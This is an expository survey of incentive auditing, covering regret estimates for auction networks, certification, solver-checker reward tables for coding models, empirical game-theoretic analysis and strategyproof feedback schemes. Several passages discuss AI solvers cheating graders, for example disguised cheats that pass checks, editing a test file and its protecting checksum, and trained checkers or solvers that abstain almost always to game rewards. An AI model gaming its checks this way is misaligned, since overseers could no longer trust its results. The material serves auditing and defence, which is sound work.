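Later auction networks copied RegretNet's approach but searched for false bids much less thoroughly. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, January 2026) examined RegretNet and three of these later networks. It kept each trained auction fixed and changed only the search used to measure regret. The three main settings of such a search are the number of random starting bids, the number of steps taken from each, and the step size. RegretNet's final evaluation used 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps. ALGnet,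 which treats training as a game between an auctioneer and a network that proposes false bids, used 300 starts and 300 steps, with steps a hundredth the size of RegretNet's. RegretFormer used a single start and 1,000 steps.

With three bidders and ten items, ALGnet's own settings gave a regret of 0.00156. When You and colleagues raised the number of steps from 300 to 2,000, the estimate tripled to 0.00467. Also raising the number of starts to 1,000 increased it only to 0.00478. With five bidders, a three-hour search found a regret of 0.00015, while a 216.9-hour search found 0.00524, about 35 times as much.

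More computation did not always uncover more regret. On RegretFormer, a search with RegretNet's settings found a regret of 0.011, while one with ALGnet's settings found 0.144 using less than a twentieth as many total steps. The smaller step size seems to have made the difference. On RegretNet's own auction, however, ALGnet's settings found only a quarter as much regret as RegretNet's. An auditor would do better to run several different searches and keep the highest result than to put all the computation into one.

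You et al. then built a search that needs less compute and uses well-chosen starting points. It first changes the bid on one item at a time, keeping the others truthful, and tries 1,000 possible bids for each item. For ten items that means 10,000 bids, whereas trying every combination would mean 10³⁰. The gain from the best single change is already a valid lower bound on regret. The search then combines the best changes for all the items into one false bid, and runs the usual gradient steps from this bid and from each single change. For RegretFormer, it also needed 240 partly or wholly random starts.

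In the five-bidder auction, the guided search took 1.19 hours and found a regret of 0.00525, slightly more than the 216.9-hour search found. In small auctions, the team could check the guided search against an exhaustive search. With two bidders and two items, the guided search found a regret of 0.00071, compared with a true value of 0.00072 on the grid of bids they tried. The results for three bidders and ten items differed greatly between models.

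| Auction network | Regret under its own settings | Regret from the guided search |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

The guided search supported RegretNet's estimate but showed that RegretFormer's was about 70 times too low. The true figures could be even higher, because the guided search also gives only a lower bound in an auction of this size.

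Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) had tried to guard against this when they designed RegretFormer. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, they let the auction designer limit regret as a share of revenue, and they also tested each network with false bids that the search had produced for another network. They concluded that RegretFormer consistently earned more than RegretNet under the same limit, but You and colleagues think it probably earned more by giving up truthfulness.

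Training may have made the problem worse, because the penalty covers only the regret that the inner search finds. An auction that earns more revenue through regret the search misses gets a lower loss. Similarly, a developer who keeps repairing a grader until one attack tool stops succeeding may remove only the exploits that tool can find, so the final check should use a different tool.

The single-item check also gives auditors a quick way to test a search. For ALGnet with three bidders, the check took about five minutes and found a regret of 0.00217, more than the 0.00156 from ALGnet's own search, which proved that the longer search had failed. Similarly, an auditor can try a few simple exploits by hand and distrust any automated attack that does worse. But checking one change at a time misses exploits that need two changes together, such as editing a test file and the checksum that protects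 it.

### Guarantees for small cases

To prove that regret is low, an auditor needs an upper bound on it. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, calculated one for small versions of RegretNet. They rebuilt the network from piecewise-linear components, which an integer program can describe exactly by using binary variables to record which linear piece each unit is on. A solver then finds the most profitable false bid and proves that no other bid does better.

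In their tests, an ordinary gradient search found an average regret only about 60 to 80% as large as the certified average. The two averages came from different random sets of values, so the comparison is approximate. It still suggests that even a 1,000-step search misses a good part of the regret in auctions with just two items.

Each certificate covers one bidder and one set of true values, so certifying a whole auction would require infinitely many. Curry and colleagues checked 1,000 random sets in the smaller auctions and 250 in the larger ones. Average regrets were mostly around 0.01, but a few sets had a regret of about 0.1, and unchecked sets could have regrets that high too. Computing time also limits the method. One certificate took about 5 seconds with three bidders and two items, 72 seconds with three bidders and three items, and 161 seconds with two bidders and three items. Extra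 items add more time than extra bidders because they add dimensions to the false bid. The team tested at most three bidders and three items, and the networks in its main tests had one or two hidden layers of 128 units. A reward model built from a language model has billions of weights and takes text as input, so the method is far from being able to certify one.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, obtained guarantees from samples of the other bidders' values instead. Their method chooses a grid of possible true values and false reports, calculates the average gain for each pair, and takes the largest. The difficulty is that a bidder's gain can jump between grid points.

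In one example from Balcan and colleagues, a bidder values an item at 1 and a rival's sampled bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85. In a first-price auction, a bid just above 0.85 always wins and gains almost 0.15. A grid with steps of 0.25 includes 0.75, which never wins, and 1, which wins but gains nothing, so the estimated regret is zero. They proved that a fine enough grid avoids this error as long as the bidders' values do not cluster too tightly. They also added a margin for the limited number of samples, so that the total is an upper bound on the true regret with high probability.

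The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. It also grows with the size of the auction. In two common auctions for identical units, its main term is proportional to the square of the number of units, so going from one unit to ten could require 10,000 times as many samples for the same margin. The grid grows even faster as each bidder has more values. With steps of 0.01, one value per bidder gives about 10,000 pairs of true and false values, while three give about a trillion. The result also covers only a bidder's average gain over the values that rivals are likely to have. Balcan and colleagues write that the largest possible gain cannot be estimated from samples.

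Sampling does work for a fixed list of exploits. Suppose an auditor tries 26 known exploits on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, with rewards between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that all 26 average rewards are within about 0.06 of their true averages over the whole collection. The auditor can estimate the average reward from each exploit without attacking every task. This bound doesn't cover exploits outside the list, and the sample could easily miss a rare but badly broken task.

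### Tuning the rewards of a solver and a checker

Agarwal and colleagues applied mechanism design directly to training. In their theoretical model of a solver and a checker, a harsher penalty for wrong answers can reduce checking without increasing honesty. To test the approach, they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, one as the solver and one as the checker. The solver writes a Python program or abstains. The checker reads the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or abstains. The benchmark's own tests determine whether the program is correct.

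The designer gives each result a value: 1 for a correct program that the checker does not flag, 0.5 for a wrong one that it catches, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that gets through. The solver and checker train on a separate table of rewards, and the designer must find a table that leads them to produce high-value results. Nobody can calculate in advance how the models will respond to a table, so Agarwal and colleagues treated the choice as a bandit problem, in which a controller repeatedly picks from options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. In each of 80 rounds, their controller picked one of eight reward tables, trained the solver and then the checker for 75 steps each, and measured the designer's value on held-out problems.

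Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's responses, counting abstentions as responses. The share stayed near 60% in the three main comparison runs, and 28.6% is 52% below the best of them. On 400 newer problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the share was 56.8%, which is 32% below the 84.0% for a pair of models trained on fixed rewards of 0 and 1.

Much of this improvement came from abstaining. The solver tended to abstain on problems it was more likely to fail. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the held-out problems, it failed 86% of those it would have skipped and 58% of all of them. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems than the solver trained on fixed rewards, and it scored lower on the designer's values than the original model did before this training. The share of wrong programs is also easy to game by abstaining. Another solver, trained alone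 with a small reward for abstaining, abstained 97.5% of the time, so only 1% of its responses were wrong programs.

One comparison run, which used the controller's default reward table throughout, illustrates a flaw in that table. A little over halfway through training, the checker was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the table gave the checker too little reason to keep inspecting once correct programs became common. The checker received 1 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm and −0.15 for a test that missed a bug. Abstaining earned 0.05 if the program was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

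Suppose the checker's tests catch half of the wrong programs and raise false alarms on a quarter of the correct ones. When 60% of programs are wrong, writing a test earns 0.155 on average and abstaining earns 0.02. When only 20% are wrong, writing a test loses 0.115 and abstaining earns 0.04. An auditor who calculated regret only for the models' starting behaviour would have approved the table. Finding the flaw would have required repeating the calculation for a better solver, which takes a few minutes and no training.

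It is less clear that the controller's choices produced the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues defend the default table as a strong comparison because the controller's final estimates ranked it third of the eight, only 0.0063 below the best. But those estimates describe models that had already trained under changing rewards, so they do not show how well the table would do if used from the start. The eight estimates were also close, ranging from 0.260 to 0.278, and the controller picked each table 8 to 11 times, which is almost the same as rotating through them. A run that rotated through the tables in a fixed order would show whether the controller's learning mattered or changing the rewards was enough. Each method also had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the difference.

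A more basic objection is that the method needs a correct verdict on each disputed answer. In these experiments the verdict came from the benchmark's tests, but incentive audits are needed because such tests can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues extend their theory to a judge that makes mistakes. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 0.5 for wrong answers, inspecting a quarter of the answers was enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the judge rejects 80% of wrong answers but also 20% of correct ones, the checker has to inspect about 42%. If those rates are 60% and 40%, even inspecting every answer is not enough. If the judge rejects an exploit no more often than honest work, no inspection rate or penalty can make the exploit unprofitable.

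## Simulating the participants with empirical game-theoretic analysis

Agarwal and colleagues had to train a solver and a checker to find out how the two would respond to each table of rewards. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates such responses from simulations. The analyst chooses a few strategies for each participant, plays them against one another, and uses the results to work out which combination would be stable. Researchers developed the method for situations too complex to write down and solve as equations (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2024). They have used it most for auctions and financial markets, and also for poker and cyber-security.

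### From strategies to an equilibrium

The analyst first lists some strategies for each participant. A strategy is a complete way of behaving, such as a hand-written rule or a trained model. A simulator runs every combination of strategies many times, and the average payoffs from each combination fill one cell of a table. This table is the empirical game, and standard algorithms can find its equilibrium. The analyst then looks for a strategy outside the table that would earn more against this equilibrium. If the analyst finds one, they add it, simulate the new combinations and solve the game again.

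Suppose a solver can work honestly or cheat, and a checker can check an answer or let it through. Honest work earns the solver 0.6 on average. Cheating earns the solver 1 if the checker lets the answer through and −1 if the checker catches it. Each check subtracts 0.1 from the checker's payoff, and catching a cheat adds 1. Each cell below lists the solver's payoff first.

| Solver's strategy | Checker checks | Checker does not check |
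|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6, −0.1 | 0.6, 0 |
| Cheat | −1, 0.9 | 1, 0 |

If the checker checks a share q of the answers, cheating earns 1 − 2q on average, which equals 0.6 when q is 0.2. If the solver cheats on a share p of the answers, a check earns p − 0.1 on average, which is zero when p is 0.1. So at equilibrium, the checker checks 20% of the time and the solver cheats 10% of the time.

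Training may never settle at those rates. Wellman and colleagues note that several standard reinforcement learning algorithms are formally related to replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In the inspection game, cheating grows whenever the checker checks less than 20% of the time, and checking grows whenever the solver cheats more than 10% of the time, so the two rates cycle. If both start at 10%, cheating swings between about 2% and 27%. It averages 10% over each cycle, but 10% could be a poor forecast for a particular day.

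The method also needs at least two participants who react to each other. If the grader is a fixed set of tests, the table has only one column, and solving it means picking the row with the highest payoff, which an auditor can do with an ordinary search for regret. Simulating a game becomes worthwhile when the solver's behaviour changes another participant, such as a checker that trains alongside it, a reward model that developers keep retraining, or a group of raters who respond to one another.

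### A cheat missing from the table

Now suppose somebody thinks of a disguised cheat that passes half of all checks. It earns 1 when nobody checks and an average of 0 when somebody does, so it earns 0.8 against the old equilibrium. The solver was earning 0.6, so adding this strategy to the first table raises the old equilibrium's regret from 0 to 0.2.

In the new equilibrium, the checker checks 40% of the time, the rate at which the disguised cheat earns no more than honest work. The solver cheats 20% of the time, the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, because a check now catches a cheat only half the time. The solver no longer uses the plain cheat, which would earn only 0.2. Undetected cheats rise from 8% of all answers to 16%. A cheat that survived every check would be much worse, because it would always earn 1. The solver would use it every time and the checker would stop checking.

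An empirical game is therefore evidence only about the strategies in it. When analysts cannot calculate the true best response, they often pool the strategies from several searches into one combined game and measure regret there. This gives only a lower bound on the true regret, because the combined game may still leave out better strategies that no search found.

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tested this practice on games for which they could calculate exact best responses. Behaviour with high regret in the true game could have quite low regret in the combined one. The underestimate also differed enough between search methods to reverse their ranking. Fictitious play, which trains each new strategy against an equal mix of all the earlier ones, had higher regret than its rival in the true game but lower regret in the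 combined game. The researchers' explanation is that one method may find strategies that expose weaknesses in another method's results, while the other finds none that expose weaknesses in the first. An audit that pools exploits from three attack tools could rank graders or tools wrongly for the same reason.

### Double oracle and PSRO

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and others introduced in 2003, automates the search for missing strategies. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the current table, computes each participant's best response to it, adds these responses to the table and repeats. If neither best response is new, the equilibrium of the small table is also an equilibrium of the full game.

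In the inspection game, for example, suppose the table starts with only honest work and no checking, and the oracle picks the plain cheat when the two cheats would earn the same. The regret shown below is the larger of the two participants' regrets in the full game.

| Round | Strategy added | Cheating at equilibrium | Checking at equilibrium | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |
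| 2 | Plain cheat | 100% | 0% | 0.9 |
| 3 | Checking | 10% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 4 | Disguised cheat | 20% | 40% | 0 |

Regret more than doubled in the second round before it fell. Wellman and colleagues give a four-strategy example in which regret rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then drops to zero when the last strategy is added. An analyst who runs out of time cannot tell from the trend in regret how much the analysis is still missing.

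No formula gives the best response when a policy takes hundreds of steps at a command line. In 2017, Lanctot and others at DeepMind proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which use reinforcement learning to approximate it. In each round, a meta-strategy solver computes a mix of opponents from the current table. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy for each participant against opponents drawn from that mix, and simulation fills in the new cells. PSRO is the double oracle algorithm with learned responses if the solver always returns the equilibrium, and self-play if it always returns the newest opponent. DeepMind used related ideas for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, tracking equilibria among the many policies that training produced.

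In a reward audit, PSRO would train a solver against the current checker, which amounts to a small training run on that reward. The run could find exploits nobody had listed, though a stronger policy might find more.

### Choosing which strategy to add

The strategy exploration problem is the choice of which strategy to add next. Responding to the exact equilibrium, the obvious choice, can add strategies that do not help. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. The first player starts with a strategy that mostly plays scissors, so the second learns rock. The first then learns an imperfect reply that scores 80% against rock, and the second learns paper to beat it.

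The second player's equilibrium strategy is now an even mix of rock and paper. The best reply is paper, so PSRO adds paper for the first player. In the real equilibrium, both players play all three moves equally often, and the first player still cannot do that by mixing the strategies in the table. Smith and colleagues instead average the second player's estimates of how good each move is and build a single opponent from the averages. That opponent plays scissors, so the first player learns rock, the move it was missing.

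Wang and Wellman describe another remedy in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023). They stop the search for an equilibrium early, once regret within the table falls below a chosen threshold, and train the next policy against this rougher mix. In two-player Leduc poker, a small poker game used for testing, the rough mix had more regret than the exact equilibrium within the table but less in the full game. Training against it also reduced regret much faster than the other methods they tried.

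However, the target with the lowest regret in the full game is not always the best one to train against. When Wang and Wellman tried it, it did worse, apparently because the target changed little between rounds and the new strategies lacked variety. Developers who repair a checker and then train the next attacker only against the repaired version may have a similar problem, since each side can become specialized in beating the other's latest strategy.

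### The cost of filling in the table

If each of n participants has s strategies, the table has sⁿ cells. Six participants with six strategies each make 46,656 combinations. When the participants are interchangeable, only the number choosing each strategy matters, which reduces the total to 462. A solver and a checker aren't interchangeable, so this reduction wouldn't apply to a typical training setup.

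PSRO adds a strategy for every participant in every round, so the payoff table grows quickly. In Wang and Wellman's three-player poker game, the table had 125,000 combinations by round 50, and they estimated each payoff from 1,000 samples. A method that simulated only the combinations needed to find an equilibrium still had to simulate 112,290. A two-player table with 50 strategies per player has only 2,500 combinations.

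Verifying an equilibrium takes fewer simulations than finding one. If six participants have six strategies each, checking a candidate equilibrium in which nobody randomises means simulating at most 30 deviations, because each participant has five alternatives. Wellman and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium for two participants with 100 strategies each by simulating only 199 of the 10,000 cells in the payoff table. But it guarantees only that nobody could gain more than half the full range of payoffs by switching strategies, which is far too loose for an audit. Guaranteeing an exact equilibrium can require simulating every cell.

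Simulation noise adds to the cost. Wellman and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per cell that makes every payoff in the table accurate to within ε at once:

runs per cell = c² × ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

Here c is the range of possible payoffs, N is the number of payoffs in the table, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The inspection game with the disguised cheat has six cells and 12 payoffs, and c is 2. It needs about 4,900 runs per cell, or 30,000 in total, to keep the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The equilibrium would then have a regret of at most 0.1 among the listed strategies, which is small enough to detect the disguised cheat's gain of 0.2. A table with 100 times as many cells would need about 8,600 runs per cell, or over 5 million in total, which would be expensive if each run is a language model's attempt at a long coding task.

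Too few runs can also produce false equilibria. Wellman and colleagues simulated 100 random auction games with three bidders and found many false equilibria after 100 runs per cell. Adding runs steadily reduced their number. But the formula is conservative, and analysts can often learn more by resampling the data they already have. In one small auction with 20 runs per cell, a related formula allowed for payoff errors of up to 5.63, too large to be useful. Resampling gave an upper bound on regret of 0.72 with 95% confidence, and the true regret was 0.01.

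Analysts can also run fewer simulations if they correct for luck. In the supply-chain competition, one simulated game took seven hours of processor time, and much of the variation in profits came from random customer demand. Adjusting for demand cut the number of simulations needed by up to half. An auditor could similarly adjust for the difficulty of the tasks each strategy happened to get.

### The supply-chain competition

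The Trading Agent Competition tested the method against real participants who wanted to exploit its rules. In its supply-chain game, six programs from different teams act as rival computer makers for 220 simulated days. They buy components, assemble PCs and sell them, and the program with the highest average profit wins. The organisers wanted teams to work on problems such as scheduling and adapting to changes in demand.

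The 2003 rules had a flaw in the formula for component prices. A supplier charged half the base price when all of its capacity was free and raised the price towards the full amount as orders came in, so no component was ever cheaper than on the first day. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues report in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* that one team ordered 8,000 of each component from each supplier in its first qualifying game. By the second seeding round, most teams were placing very large orders on the first day, before anyone knew what customers would want. In one semi-final heat, all six programs lost money on average.

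The designers had foreseen a related exploit, in which a program blocks its rivals by requesting more components than a supplier can make and then declining the offer. They added a penalty that gave such programs lower priority in later requests. The penalty was too small to deter the University of Michigan team, which expected priority after the first day to matter little. Its program, Deep Maize, asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, or 170 days of production, and finished second in the final.

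For 2004, the organisers changed the price formula, divided the customer market into segments and began charging programs for storing stock. First-day orders remained very high in the qualifying round, so they raised storage costs fivefold. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that first-day orders were still 14% higher than in 2003, excluding games in which a program blocked the others.

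After the tournament, Kiekintveld and colleagues used an empirical game to find out why. They ran copies of Deep Maize that could differ only in the size of their first-day order, from zero to 1.5 times a standard amount in six steps. They tried five levels of annual storage costs, from zero to 200%, and played 2,670 games over six months. These games covered about a tenth of the possible combinations, so they looked for combinations in which no program could gain more than $2.5 million from any deviation they had tried.

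At the tournament's average storage cost of 100%, the analysis predicted that first-day orders would take up between a third and a half of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game. The real programs ordered somewhat more. Higher storage costs did reduce early buying, as the organisers had hoped, but not by enough. A straight-line extrapolation suggested that a cost of 320% would bring orders down to about 22% of capacity, still more than the team considered desirable. When the team simulated that cost, orders took up 30 to 37% of capacity, and the programs almost always lost money.

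In *Empirical Mechanism Design*, Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) turned this approach into a general method for choosing rules, in which the designer solves an empirical game for each candidate setting. They concluded that no reasonable storage cost would have been likely to solve the problem. The organisers could have learned this by running the analysis before the tournament, although six months of simulation would not have fitted between a qualifying round and a final.

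The study explains a known result, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. The tolerance was also loose, since $2.5 million is about a quarter of the winner's average profit of $10.28 million. The most serious limitation is that the table left out blocking, which was pivotal in the 2004 final. The new price formula had made Deep Maize's version of the exploit useless, but a program called FreeAgent won the tournament with another version, blocking only the cheaper components and buying processors early like the other programs. The simulations ran on the competition's own server, so their payoffs came from the actual rules, but that accuracy could not make up for the missing strategy.

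The organisers redesigned the market after the second competition. In the new design, described by Collins, Ketter and Sadeh (2010) in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents*, suppliers hold back about half of their future capacity and track how often each program follows through on offers. Large early orders can no longer take all the supply, and false requests lead to higher prices later. Collins and colleagues judge from years of games between programs from 75 teams that manipulation serious enough to defeat the game's purpose has disappeared, though Collins led the redesign, so their judgement is not independent. They also report that programs still commonly mislead their rivals by making a few offers far below the market price.

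### Market manipulation and training rewards

Researchers have also used empirical games to study spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to fill them so that others misjudge demand. Wellman and colleagues describe work by Wang and others (2021) that simulated 18 financial market configurations, each with and without a manipulator. The researchers solved for the traders' equilibrium strategies in each case, then compared how well spoofing worked, how accurate prices were and how well traders did. Solving for equilibrium allowed honest traders to adapt to the manipulator, which they could not do in a test with fixed strategies. Because the markets and traders were simulated, the comparison shows how spoofing changes the model's equilibrium, but not how well the model predicts spoofing on a real exchange.

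An auditor could make the same comparison for a feedback protocol by solving it with and without a rater who wants to push the scores in one direction. The strategies would be easy to list, since raters report numbers or choices, and the payoff table would stay small if the raters were interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues describe ways to approximate a large group with a few representative players. One study used this kind of approximation for financial markets with up to 216 traders.

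Policies are harder to cover. Wang and Wellman faced a similar difficulty in a network-security game where an attacker and a defender can each act on any subset of 100 points, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ actions at each step. They therefore trained 125 varied strategies and limited the analysis to them. Their results show which method solves this reduced game fastest, but an attack outside the 125 could still break the solution.

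Language models may make it easier to widen the set. Wellman and colleagues expect foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, to offer a new way to build game models. In a reward audit, a foundation model could write exploits as plans, and the training environment could serve as the simulator. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with reward tables already resembles empirical mechanism design, but it did not include a payoff table of named strategies, so it could not show which alternative behaviour would have given a participant a higher payoff. An auditor who built such a table could test a proposed penalty against every exploit on the list before training, to see whether it removes the incentive to cheat or, like the storage costs, only reduces it.

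## Proofs and experiments on feedback from people

Because raters submit only numbers or choices, an auditor can often work out their incentives on paper. Suppose three raters want a chatbot's formality at levels 2, 3 and 7, and the developer uses the average of their reports. If all three report honestly, the average is 4, but the third rater can raise it to 7 by reporting 16.

If the developer uses the median instead, honest reports give 3. The third rater cannot raise it by exaggerating, because the median stays at 3 however high the highest report is. The first rater cannot lower it either, and the second already has the level they want, so the median is strategyproof here. Averaging does even worse when all three raters exaggerate. On a scale from 0 to 20, the third rater reports 20, the other two report 0, and the average settles at 6.7, although two of the three wanted 3 or less.

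### The price of strategyproofness

Real feedback covers many traits at once, and raters usually compare two responses instead of naming a level. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each rater gives a weight to every feature of a response, such as humour or length, and values the response at the weighted sum of its features. Each rater labels a fixed set of pairs, and the larger the difference in value, the more likely they are to choose the response they value more. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models. Raters care only about how the final policy behaves. A strategic rater makes up false weights and labels every pair according to them. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across all raters.

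Suppose, following one of their examples, that the first rater values only humour and the second only detail, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on humour and zero on detail. A method that maximises total value chooses A if both raters are honest. But the first rater can pretend to dislike detail by reporting a weight of −1 for it, which cancels the second rater's weight. The method then chooses B, so the first rater's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

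A single rater who misreports their preferences can wipe out almost all the value of the chosen response. Suppose ten raters care slightly about clarity, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about jokes. Response A is very clear. Response B has one faint joke, worth 0.01 to the eleventh rater, and many footnotes, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to care about footnotes with the maximum weight of 1, B narrowly beats A, and the total value to the raters falls from about 1 to 0.01. The example depends on the other ten having weak preferences, since one rater's maximum weight has to outweigh all of theirs combined.

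Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible value in the worst case, however much data the developer collects. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule that can select any of three or more options, and does not use chance, must always pick one particular voter's favourite. Suppose there are ten voters, and the deciding voter's favourite is worthless to the other nine, who share a different favourite that is almost as good for the deciding voter. The rule then achieves about a tenth of the possible value. The loss is small if the ten mostly agree.

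To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that training can set each feature anywhere in its range, independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own labels, with a margin of error. It takes the median weight on each feature and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable errors within those margins. Because the features are independent, only the sign of each median matters. The policy has as much of a feature as possible if the median is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. A rater who likes humour therefore gains nothing by exaggerating that preference, and claiming to dislike humour can only make the policy less humorous.

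Estimation errors weaken this guarantee, because a weight near zero can come out with the wrong sign. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain by lying is

κ × √(d/n)

Here n is the number of labels per rater, d is the number of features, and κ is larger when the labelled pairs cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many labels halve the possible gain. On the same terms, the policy falls short of the best average value by at most

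√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n)

where κ* measures how poorly the labels cover the best policy. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total, to stop the second term from growing.

For the first term, the proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights is close to their average, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. Suppose two-thirds of raters mildly dislike humour, with a weight of −1, and a third love it, with a weight of 3. The average weight is +1/3, so the best policy is as funny as possible. The median is −1, so the algorithm removes the humour, however many raters and labels it has. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since jokes make a response longer. Support for the algorithm comes from proofs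 rather than trials with real raters.

### Paying for influence

A developer can use payments to make honest reporting each participant's best choice while still choosing the option with the highest total value. The standard scheme, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG), extends the second-price auction. Each participant pays the amount by which their report leaves the others worse off.

Suppose three groups of customers share a model, and the developer has to choose between a formal and a casual version. The formal version is worth 60 to the first group, and the casual one is worth 30 to the second and 20 to the third. The developer chooses the formal version, and the first group pays 50, the amount the others lose by not getting the casual one. If the second group claims 50 instead of 30, the casual version wins by 70 to 60. The second group then pays 40 for a version worth 30 to it, because the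 first group loses 60 and the third gains 20.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to groups that each submit a reward model and state their size. It proves that without payments, a group can usually gain by lying, for instance by understating the value of its least favourite responses. The paper also reports tests on Llama 2 7B, a small language model, with pairs of simulated groups, such as one that wanted harmless responses and one that wanted humour. In these tests, a group lied by overstating its size or by exaggerating its differences from the other group. Both lies produced a model that the lying group liked better, but the payments outweighed the gain, so the group was better off being honest in every setting tested.

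To calculate the payments, the developer needs to know what the best model would have been without each group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can use checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but loses the guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee, but the developer may end up paying the groups.

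Approximation is also a problem for the main run. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that VCG may stop being strategyproof if the developer uses a model that is not exactly optimal, and finding the exact optimum is intractable. Sun and colleagues simplified the problem in their experiments by choosing the best of a limited set of ready-made hybrid models.

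VCG also requires people to put a price on their opinions. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each participant's costs from pairwise choices. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices. The planner must know which features determine the costs and how consistently people choose. The test case was a local electricity market. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asks each rater to assign probabilities to the candidate answers and designs charges that make honest probabilities optimal. It assumes that raters want the combined opinion to be close to their own.

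VCG fails badly when participants collude. If the second and third groups in the earlier example both claim 100, the casual version wins by 200 to 60. Either claim alone would have been enough to win, so neither group pays anything. VCG also doesn't prevent inattention, because it relies on people caring how the model turns out. A contractor who will never use the model has no reason to lie about it, but also has no reason to read the responses carefully.

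A payment rule can also be modeled on a truthful auction but fail to be truthful itself. In *VickreyFeedback*, Zhang and Duan (2024) propose that four language models offer responses to an instruction. The buyer takes the two with the highest declared quality and pays both suppliers the second-highest figure. They measure quality by length. If the two longest responses have 400 and 300 tokens (word fragments), each supplier receives 300. The second supplier can pad its response to 399 tokens and receive 399, because its own report sets its payment. The experiments assumed honest reports, so they could not reveal this flaw, but an auditor could find it by hand in a few minutes.

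### Paying for agreement

To keep raters attentive, a developer has to pay them for good judgments, but subjective questions have no answer key. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two older mechanisms that can elicit honest answers without one: Bayesian truth serum (Prelec, 2004) and peer prediction (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005).

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. One version of the payment is

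ln( P(peer's report, given the rater's report) / P(peer's report) )

Suppose careful raters call half of all responses good, and any two of them agree 80% of the time. A rater then receives ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, when the peer agrees, and loses 0.92 when the peer disagrees. On average, a careful rater earns 0.19 per response by reporting honestly and loses 0.64 by reversing every report, while a rater who clicks at random loses 0.22. Careful, honest raters therefore earn about 0.42 more per response than those who click at random.

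The designer has to know these probabilities. If they are fixed, two raters who agree to call everything good earn 0.47 every time. Re-estimating the probabilities from the reports removes that profit, because a report that never changes doesn't help predict the other rater's. But the two could agree to call a response good whenever it is longer than usual. Their reports would always match and still split evenly between good and bad, which earns ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, over three times the payment for honest reports. The payment also rewards raters who don't conspire but separately discover that length is easier to judge than accuracy and use it instead.

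With Bayesian truth serum, the designer does not need to know the probabilities. Each rater answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the raters predicted. If 40% of raters call a response misleading and the typical prediction was 25%, that answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The scheme relies on the assumption that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. The original version needs a large group, and the extra predictions make each judgment slower and more expensive.

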